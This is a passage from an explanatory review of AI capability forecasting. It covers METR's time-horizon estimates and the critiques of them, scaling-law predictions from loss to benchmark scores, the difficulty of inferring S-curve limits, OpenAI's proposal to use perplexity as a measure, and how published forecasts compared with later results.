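METR also tried other ways of estimating the horizons. One version capped the chance of success at 99.5%, even for very short tasks, to allow for occasional slips. Another used the same slope for all models, and some assumed no particular curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable versions differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of the alternatives gave recent models 50% horizons up to 35% shorter than the standard method did.

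METR tested how well each version predicts by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the model's results on the missing family. The version with a single shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. Percentages in the note imply that this version gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours, which looks like a better central estimate than 12 hours.

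The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, which includes a task that Opus 4.5 had never completed and Opus 4.6 completed every time.

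Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model also does well on other optimisation problems, so the successes are probably real. Even so, a few tasks account for nearly five hours of the estimate.

### Errors in the human times

The curve treats the length of each task as exactly known, but people differ in how long they take. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times lie within a factor of about three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is about four. The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly such estimates, because people had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more while being timed.

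Random errors in the recorded task lengths can bias estimates of a model's horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. If a model solves a "24-hour" task that really takes eight hours, its estimated horizon will be too long. The 80% horizon tends to be too short, because a hard task with too short a recorded time adds failures at lengths where the model should be reliable.

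METR tried two ways of estimating how much errors in task lengths affect its results. The first was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that the long horizons are not caused by tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated. This also shows how far the method extrapolates, since no task in that version counted as longer than eight hours.

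The second method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), starts from the fact that nobody can remove the errors but anyone can add more. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, fitted the curve again and repeated this 200 times for each amount of added noise. It then described the effect with the formula

horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ),

where λ is the amount of added noise and c is a constant that METR estimates from the simulations. At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise already in the data. Setting λ to −1 therefore gives an estimate of the horizon without any noise.

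For Opus 4.6, one extra dose of noise raised the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on average. Dividing 12 hours by that factor gives a noise-free horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. But in individual simulations, the increase ranged from zero to 150%, which would put the noise-free horizon between about 5 and 12 hours. The method also needs an unusually strong form of the convergence assumption, because it estimates the horizon at a noise level where nobody can measure it. METR warns against relying on the exact numbers.

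*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. The reanalysis also counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the successful times. If three people try a task and only one finishes, the finisher's time probably understates how hard the task is for the group. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which works against the correction for noise.

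A systematic error in the human times matters more. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, a rise from one hour to eight becomes a rise from two hours to sixteen, which is still three doublings.

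This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, but didn't have the data to check. Suppose the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks. The slower group would need 16 hours for the long tasks, so progress from the short tasks to the long ones would be four doublings instead of three.

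Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend than ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times. When METR moved to the 228 tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend became steeper because the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Both trends are exponential, but they imply different horizons after a few years.

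### Do the tasks resemble real work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. His first objection is that the tasks are too tidy. A program can mark them, they involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR itself listed these differences from real work in the original paper and scored most tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model available then succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

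METR accepts most of this, saying that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's day of work, and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR (2026) adds that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between fields. They are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

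For some kinds of work, length may not be a useful measure of difficulty. On a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR's researcher didn't know why. When METR compared fields, it excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if success depended too weakly on how long the tasks take humans.

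Witkin's stronger objection is about the people whose times define the scale. For the original HCAST tasks, METR had 286 successful timings of 97 tasks, or about three per task, mostly from people it found through its employees' professional networks. These people earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money if they worked slowly.

The bonuses for success and for being the fastest may not have fully removed the incentive to work slowly. If a task takes people four hours on average and pays $100 an hour, someone who stretches it to six hours earns another $200. The bonus for being fastest is $400, so a person with a one-in-three chance of winning it loses $133 on average by slowing down. If slow work inflated all the times by the same percentage, it would lengthen every horizon but would not change the doubling time.

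Another complaint is that the testers were new to the code. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that most programmers know their project well, so METR should compare models with people who have had time to get used to the code. METR replies that its two-hour tasks represent what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that its times probably overstate what an expert would need. This definition makes the measure clear, but a 12-hour horizon may then correspond to much less than 12 hours of work by the person who normally does the job.

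Critics have also worried that public solutions and narrow training could inflate the results. Witkin estimated that around a third of the HCAST tasks in the original set had public solutions. METR later checked results on private tasks alone and found that most models did about as well, which resolves much of this concern. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, without using any of METR's tasks. Keeping the tasks private doesn't prevent this, but a larger and more varied set reduces the gain.

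The last objection is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. At 80%, the first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons and notes that they have grown at similar rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would need many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on the choice of curve. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while the version with a shared slope gives about two minutes.

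### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check.

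The update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs as useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did better on the first of these, reaching a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be fairly low if a design can be near or above it without being useful to the people who rated it.

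Companies see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice. But OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference causes the gap.

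Adding longer tasks can extend METR's scale, as it did for Opus 4.5, but it doesn't help measure judgement. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" has no length in hours and no fixed distance from the rating below it, so there is no curve to extrapolate. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

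## Can results from smaller or earlier models predict what larger ones will reach?

Developers want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They usually train a series of small models, measure how results improve with size, and extend the trend. Small models are much cheaper to train. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), training one model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) costs as much as training 65,536 models with 4 million each, if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size.

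### From computing to loss, and from loss to a score

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39.

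Forecasters usually work in two steps. First they predict the loss of the large model from the losses of the small ones, most often with the formula

loss = E + F/N^a + G/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The forecaster estimates the other values from the small models' results. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a is 0.3, each doubling of N cuts the second term by 19%.

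This step works well when the small models are well trained, which takes more effort than most teams put in. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried different combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no usable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but with 256, the formula accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters.

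The second step converts the predicted loss into a score on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common formula for the best case,

score = a·e^(c·loss) + b,

where a, b and c are new constants that the forecaster fits for each task. Loss is a sensible halfway point because models that reach the same loss by different routes, such as a small model trained on a lot of text and a larger one trained on less, tend to get similar scores.

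The second step is weaker, partly because a smooth fall in loss can produce a very uneven rise in scores. Suppose a model has to get every token right in a 20-token answer. If it gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it answers 0.08% of such questions correctly. At 80% per token it answers 1.2% correctly, at 90% it answers 12%, and at 95% it answers 36%. On a test of 100 questions, models at 70% and 80% per token would both be expected to score close to zero, so the test would barely distinguish them.

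Loss is also an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with any particular task. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that open models with the same loss scored differently on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. They also trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on some tasks.

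To solve this, they give each token a weight, chosen so that the weighted loss predicts scores. This reduced the typical error to about three percentage points on six benchmarks. But they learned the weights from models whose scores they already knew, so the method can't help with a task on which every model still scores zero.

### Predicting GPT-4's coding scores

The best-known success of this kind of forecasting is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and recorded these predictions before training finished. For a group of problems, it assumed that

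average of −ln(success rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is the computing used for training, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

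The formula works only if every small model has a success rate above zero on every problem, so OpenAI could use it only on problems that small models sometimes solved. A larger model's success is least surprising on those problems. The formula also can't describe a success rate that levels off below 100%, because its right-hand side shrinks to zero as C grows.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tried to forecast scores on many more tasks. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark, covering 51 models from six families. They trained a program to predict each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid results at random, its predictions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the hidden scores.

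These predictions mostly filled gaps between known scores. For example, the program might see a model's score with one worked example and with three, and have to guess the score with two. When the team hid whole families of models together with whole tasks, the share of variation explained fell to 86%. Larger models were also harder to predict than smaller ones, which is a problem for extending the trend upwards.

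Some sudden jumps, including one in modified arithmetic, were easy to predict, probably because the program's data already included the same jump in other models or with other numbers of examples. The program would not have had such data when predicting the first model to make that jump.

### Measuring abilities before they show up in scores

Some jumps appear only because the test is too coarse. Suppose we train five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and their chances of solving a task on each attempt are 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If each model makes 100 attempts, the first three will probably never succeed, the fourth will succeed about once and the fifth about ten times. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the success rate has risen tenfold at every step. On a logarithmic scale the five rates lie on a straight line, so someone who could measure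 the first three could have predicted the other two.

Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured low success rates by letting a model keep trying until it had succeeded a fixed number of times. If r successes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. When successes are rare, the typical relative error is about 1/√r, so 100 successes give the rate to within about 10%, however low it is.

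The method takes r/p attempts on average, which would be about 100,000 for the third model in the example and ten million for the first. It also requires an automatic way to check answers.

With these finer measurements, Hu and colleagues predicted the score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters on a programming benchmark before training it, and the prediction was off by 0.05%. Finer measurement can show that an apparent jump was gradual, but the improvement may still be hard to extrapolate. On some tasks, the success rate rose faster and faster even on their finer scale, so a standard trend fitted to the small models would have been too low.

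### How often the second step fails

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues (2024), which had reported that scores on such tasks scale reliably. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. The team compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two collections looked equally good when the team measured loss on C4 text, but C4 looked much better than RedPajama when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which collection looked better.

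Trends also differed between studies. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in a second study, which set up the test slightly differently. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre's results, because the losses of the models in the second study were too close together to reveal one.

The 39% figure measures how often one kind of formula fits, in one set of models. A task with a sudden jump counts as a failure even if some other curve could describe it, so the share of tasks that are predictable in some way may be higher. But a forecaster with a new task doesn't know in advance which kind of curve it will follow, and the small models' scores may all fall on the flat part before a jump.

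In their later work, Lourie, Cho and colleagues were more optimistic about loss when the training data stay the same. Models with equal loss then have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. This agrees with the results of Ge, Xing and colleagues, whose two series differed only in their data. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs trained on the same data. Loss is a much less reliable guide to the next generation of models, which will usually train on different data.

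### Why the start of an S-curve doesn't reveal its limit

The five success rates in the earlier example can't keep rising tenfold, because the next two would be 100% and 1,000%. Any score with a maximum has to level off, and forecasters often describe this with an S-curve. The difficulty is that S-curves with very different limits can start out almost the same. Take the curves

60/(1 + 60e^(−t)) and 100/(1 + 100e^(−t)),

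where t could stand for time or for the logarithm of computing.

| t | Score if the limit is 60 | Score if the limit is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 29 | 35 |
| 5 | 43 | 60 |
| 8 | 59 | 97 |

At t = 2, the scores differ by 0.3 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves a score of this size by about 0.8 points. The test would need about 27,000 questions for the gap to be twice the typical error.

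Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the limit L shows where the problem comes from:

score = 1/(1/L + e^(−t)).

The limit affects the score only through 1/L, which is 0.017 for the first curve and 0.010 for the second. At t = 0, e^(−t) is 1, so the difference between the two limits hardly matters. The 1/L term becomes larger than e^(−t) only after the score passes half its limit. That halfway point is also the turning point, where growth begins to slow. Someone who can see the turning point can estimate the limit by doubling the score there, but earlier data contain very little information about the limit.

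The example is also easier than most real forecasts, because both curves have the same known growth rate. A forecaster usually has to estimate that rate from the same few points.

In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR points out that the first part of an S-curve looks very much like exponential growth. METR concludes that without evidence that time horizons are levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if" they will.

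In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani thought there might already be evidence of levelling off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, which implies a limit of a few hours. The mean squared error of their curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. But they chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the short horizons of early models as much weight as the long ones. They acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

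They also fitted a more complicated curve to the same data, with one S-curve for the basic model's abilities and another for the gains from reasoning. Its turning points were in November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. The date of the main slowdown therefore differed by a year between two reasonable versions of the same idea, enough to change whether it had already begun. Ge, Bastani and Bastani presented their work as a demonstration that such forecasts are fragile, rather than as a forecast of their own, and their results support this. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month, was already 12 hours.

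*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with an item response model and tries four assumptions about how ability grows over time. All four fit the existing results about equally well. The table gives the average forecast under each assumption for when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years.

| Assumed growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
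| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a limit | Almost never | Almost never |

The data therefore don't show whether month-long tasks are about a year or two away or out of reach. Forecasters who expect a limit must base that expectation on something else, such as the cost of computing. Forecasters in other fields also tend to see limits too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which have repeatedly predicted that the fall would soon slow while actual rates kept dropping.

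The same difficulty affects the first step of the two-step method, where the floor E is the limit. Lourie, Cho and colleagues repeated their fit on separate samples of small models. The fitted curves agreed near the data but had very different floors, so they diverged at larger sizes.

The choice between a shared floor and separate floors can reverse a practical decision. The team compared two language model designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. When each design had its own floor, the curves suggested that the first would overtake the second at sizes larger than any the team had tested. When both shared a floor, the second stayed ahead. The team preferred the second design, partly because it did better at the sizes they had measured.

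### Using the best existing models as a guide

Another approach uses the scores of existing models instead of loss. According to Ge, Xing and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues (2024) took published benchmark results and used principal component analysis to summarise many related scores in a few numbers, then studied how these numbers rise with computing. Researchers can use this method to combine models from many developers without training a new series, but the result depends on which benchmarks they include.

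Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, build on this work but look at the best models instead of the average. They estimate the score a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of computing for pretraining, the main stage of training on text, once the model has also had the usual later training. This capability boundary is the 98% quantile of the scores reached by models trained with that amount of computing, so about 2% of models should score above it. Using the single best score would have made the boundary depend too much on outliers.

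The boundary is an S-curve,

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz),

where z is the logarithm of computing, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the item response model, and y₀ + L is the limit. To fit it, the team used quantile regression. Ordinary curve fitting treats errors in both directions alike and ends up near the middle of the data. Here, a model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total penalty, and a model one point below adds only 0.02. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty for every model above it and increases it for every model below, and the two effects balance when 2% of the models are above.

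The data covered six benchmarks and came from about 5,000 models with existing scores and 2,400 more that the team tested itself, mostly open models. The table gives the estimated boundary for models trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and what happened to it as newer models came out.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Rose at first |
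| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Kept rising |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 56% | Stable |

To check whether the boundaries hold over time, the team divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025. It fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

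That result is less demanding than it sounds, because coverage can't exceed 100% and so can never be more than two points too high. It means that at most 4% of the newer models beat a curve that 2% should beat. Across ranges of computing, the S-curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing. On new models, the penalty used for fitting was about 21% lower for the S-curve than for the flat line.

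On MATH Level 5, however, the newer models kept exceeding the old boundary, mainly those trained with the most compute. In a separate fit by model size, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. For models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to only 52%.

Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, at about six per parameter per token. The two fits use different data and assumptions, but these figures suggest that the 54% in the table was far from a lasting limit for models of that size. Better training methods raised the boundary without any increase in computing.

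Knowledge may be more stable because later training adds less to it. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. That left more room for improved training methods to raise scores on mathematics.

The tests over time also don't examine extrapolation beyond the computing range of the data, which matters most for predicting larger models. Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolation by comparing consecutive periods only within the range of computing that both covered. On some benchmarks, a boundary remains valid for later models of familiar sizes, but this is much weaker evidence about a model trained with ten times more computing than any in the data.

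The team describes the boundary as a summary of current practice, which forecasters should update when new methods arrive. It also found that evaluators can keep the boundary up to date with about 20% of the testing budget, and recover nearly the same curve, if they test models that cover the whole range of computing.

### Training runs with an explicit limit

Predictions are easier when a developer holds nearly everything fixed and only trains one model for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Their formula for the success rate R after an amount of computing C is

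R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the limit. At C = C_mid the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how quickly it makes the rest. For example, if B is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), leaving out roughly the first 1,500, when results were less regular. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the new results closely followed the predicted curve. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

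When the team repeated the same training three times, the estimates of the ceiling, A, varied by about 0.02. This is one of the most precise estimates of a ceiling in the field, but it applies to one model trained with one method on one kind of problem. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and a larger starting model also raised it.

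The fitted limits were most useful for comparing training methods. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower limits, and the team could see this from the curves before doing the full runs. For instance, small batches did better at first, but larger batches overtook them as compute increased.

Accurate predictions at twice the computing don't confirm the limit, however. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one,

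R = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref),

in which b and C_ref are constants. This formula has no limit, so it would eventually predict success rates above 100%. Yet both formulas fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both made reliable predictions up to twice the computing in mathematics. On programming and planning tasks, the predictions were less reliable. The paper adds that most reinforcement learning runs end long before the curve flattens. For those runs, A is mostly a consequence of choosing a formula that has a limit.

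### Comparing models by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed going back to loss as a common measure of how advanced models are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should report perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on text their models have never seen. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that these data come from the company's internal code. Pachocki writes that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once losses fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. He expects further important abilities between 0.70 and 0.68,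 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct next token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% for the mathematics model and about 50% for the range ahead. Nothing about the increase from 40% to 47% suggests that a model will start proving theorems. Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Predicting abilities from loss is the weak second step, as Pachocki largely concedes by calling the abilities emergent and hard to predict.

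Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. Over much of that period, METR's estimated time horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to more than 3.5 hours for GPT-5. Pachocki himself acknowledges this weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

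Comparisons between companies are harder still, partly because developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the loss per token. Microsoft avoided this by using OpenAI's tokens and test data, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte of text. But even on a comparable measure, equal losses would not mean equal abilities if the companies had trained on different data.

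Besides using the measure for comparison, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date. Such a limit could be useful even if nobody knows which abilities models would have beyond it, because developers would have to stop and test before going further. But it would not restrain progress like that between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

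Choosing the number would also be difficult because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data. If this floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same step would remove only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so a limit that looks cautious on the graph could permit a very large change in what models can do.

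## How have published forecasts compared with what happened?

Backtests can make a forecasting method look more accurate than it is, because its designers may have seen the later data when they chose it. Forecasts published before the event avoid this problem. Enough forecasts of AI progress have now reached or nearly reached their target dates to compare them with what happened.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

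Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from either models' release dates or the amount of computing used to train them. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-curve.

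The team tried two options for the general measure. The first, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. The second is the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

For the backtest, the team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

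| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date predicts its abilities indirectly, by reflecting growing budgets and improving methods, so it works as long as both keep their current pace. The team used release dates for its real forecasts because developers had mostly stopped publishing how much computing they used. It used Elo ratings because nearly every leading model had one, although PC-1 had done slightly better in the backtest, which was short, with some periods lasting only two months.

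### Predictions for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench (a set of cybersecurity competition tasks). On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

The forecasters made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on the first two tests. The low forecast assumed their own simple harness, which stopped after 50 messages, and the high forecast assumed the best published harness. The choice of harness already made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best one.

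Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which is close enough to January to check these forecasts. It also gives the median forecasts of those scores from 421 people the AI Digest surveyed about a year earlier.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
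| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The typical error of about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest, seems respectable for a forecast made eleven months ahead. The record scores don't test the low-elicitation forecasts, because developers don't set records with a simple harness.

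On RE-Bench, the forecast was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the human experts around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year earlier, though its evaluation covered only five of the seven tasks. That date was inside their 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, and a date can easily fall within a range that wide. They had warned that 0.73 might be too low, because METR had put little effort into elicitation when it collected the scores they used.

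The team assumed that scores could rise to 100%, or to 1.67 on RE-Bench, and estimated only how soon scores would reach those levels. Comparing its forecasts with the actual results therefore doesn't test an estimate of a ceiling.

The survey respondents used judgement instead of a fitted curve, yet they made nearly the same mistakes on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Some expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test such as Cybench for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the many models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve slightly more problems than all of them combined.

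The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected this to happen later did about as well, which suggests that the group's success was not simply a result of people who expect fast progress making forecasts for a year when progress was fast.

### Forecasting a horizon that nobody can measure

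Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in that survey, published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. She explains her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Extending that trend to the end of the year gave somewhat under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case progress had recently sped up.

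METR's own staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, they put the chance of a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 at 68% on average, and the chance of one above 32 hours at 29%. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second. They also saw around a 40% chance that there would be no clear answer, because METR might not have enough long tasks to report a comparable number.

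By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her forecast to over 100 hours. The new measurement alone could not justify so large a change. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, 12 hours would grow to about 60 hours in ten months. Reaching 100 hours would require doubling roughly every 98 days.

Cotra had another reason for expecting a jump. A task that takes a person an hour is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually breaks into smaller pieces. If models could divide projects themselves, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length. She doubted that this would fully work, since planning a six-month project well enough to hand out every piece might itself take two months.

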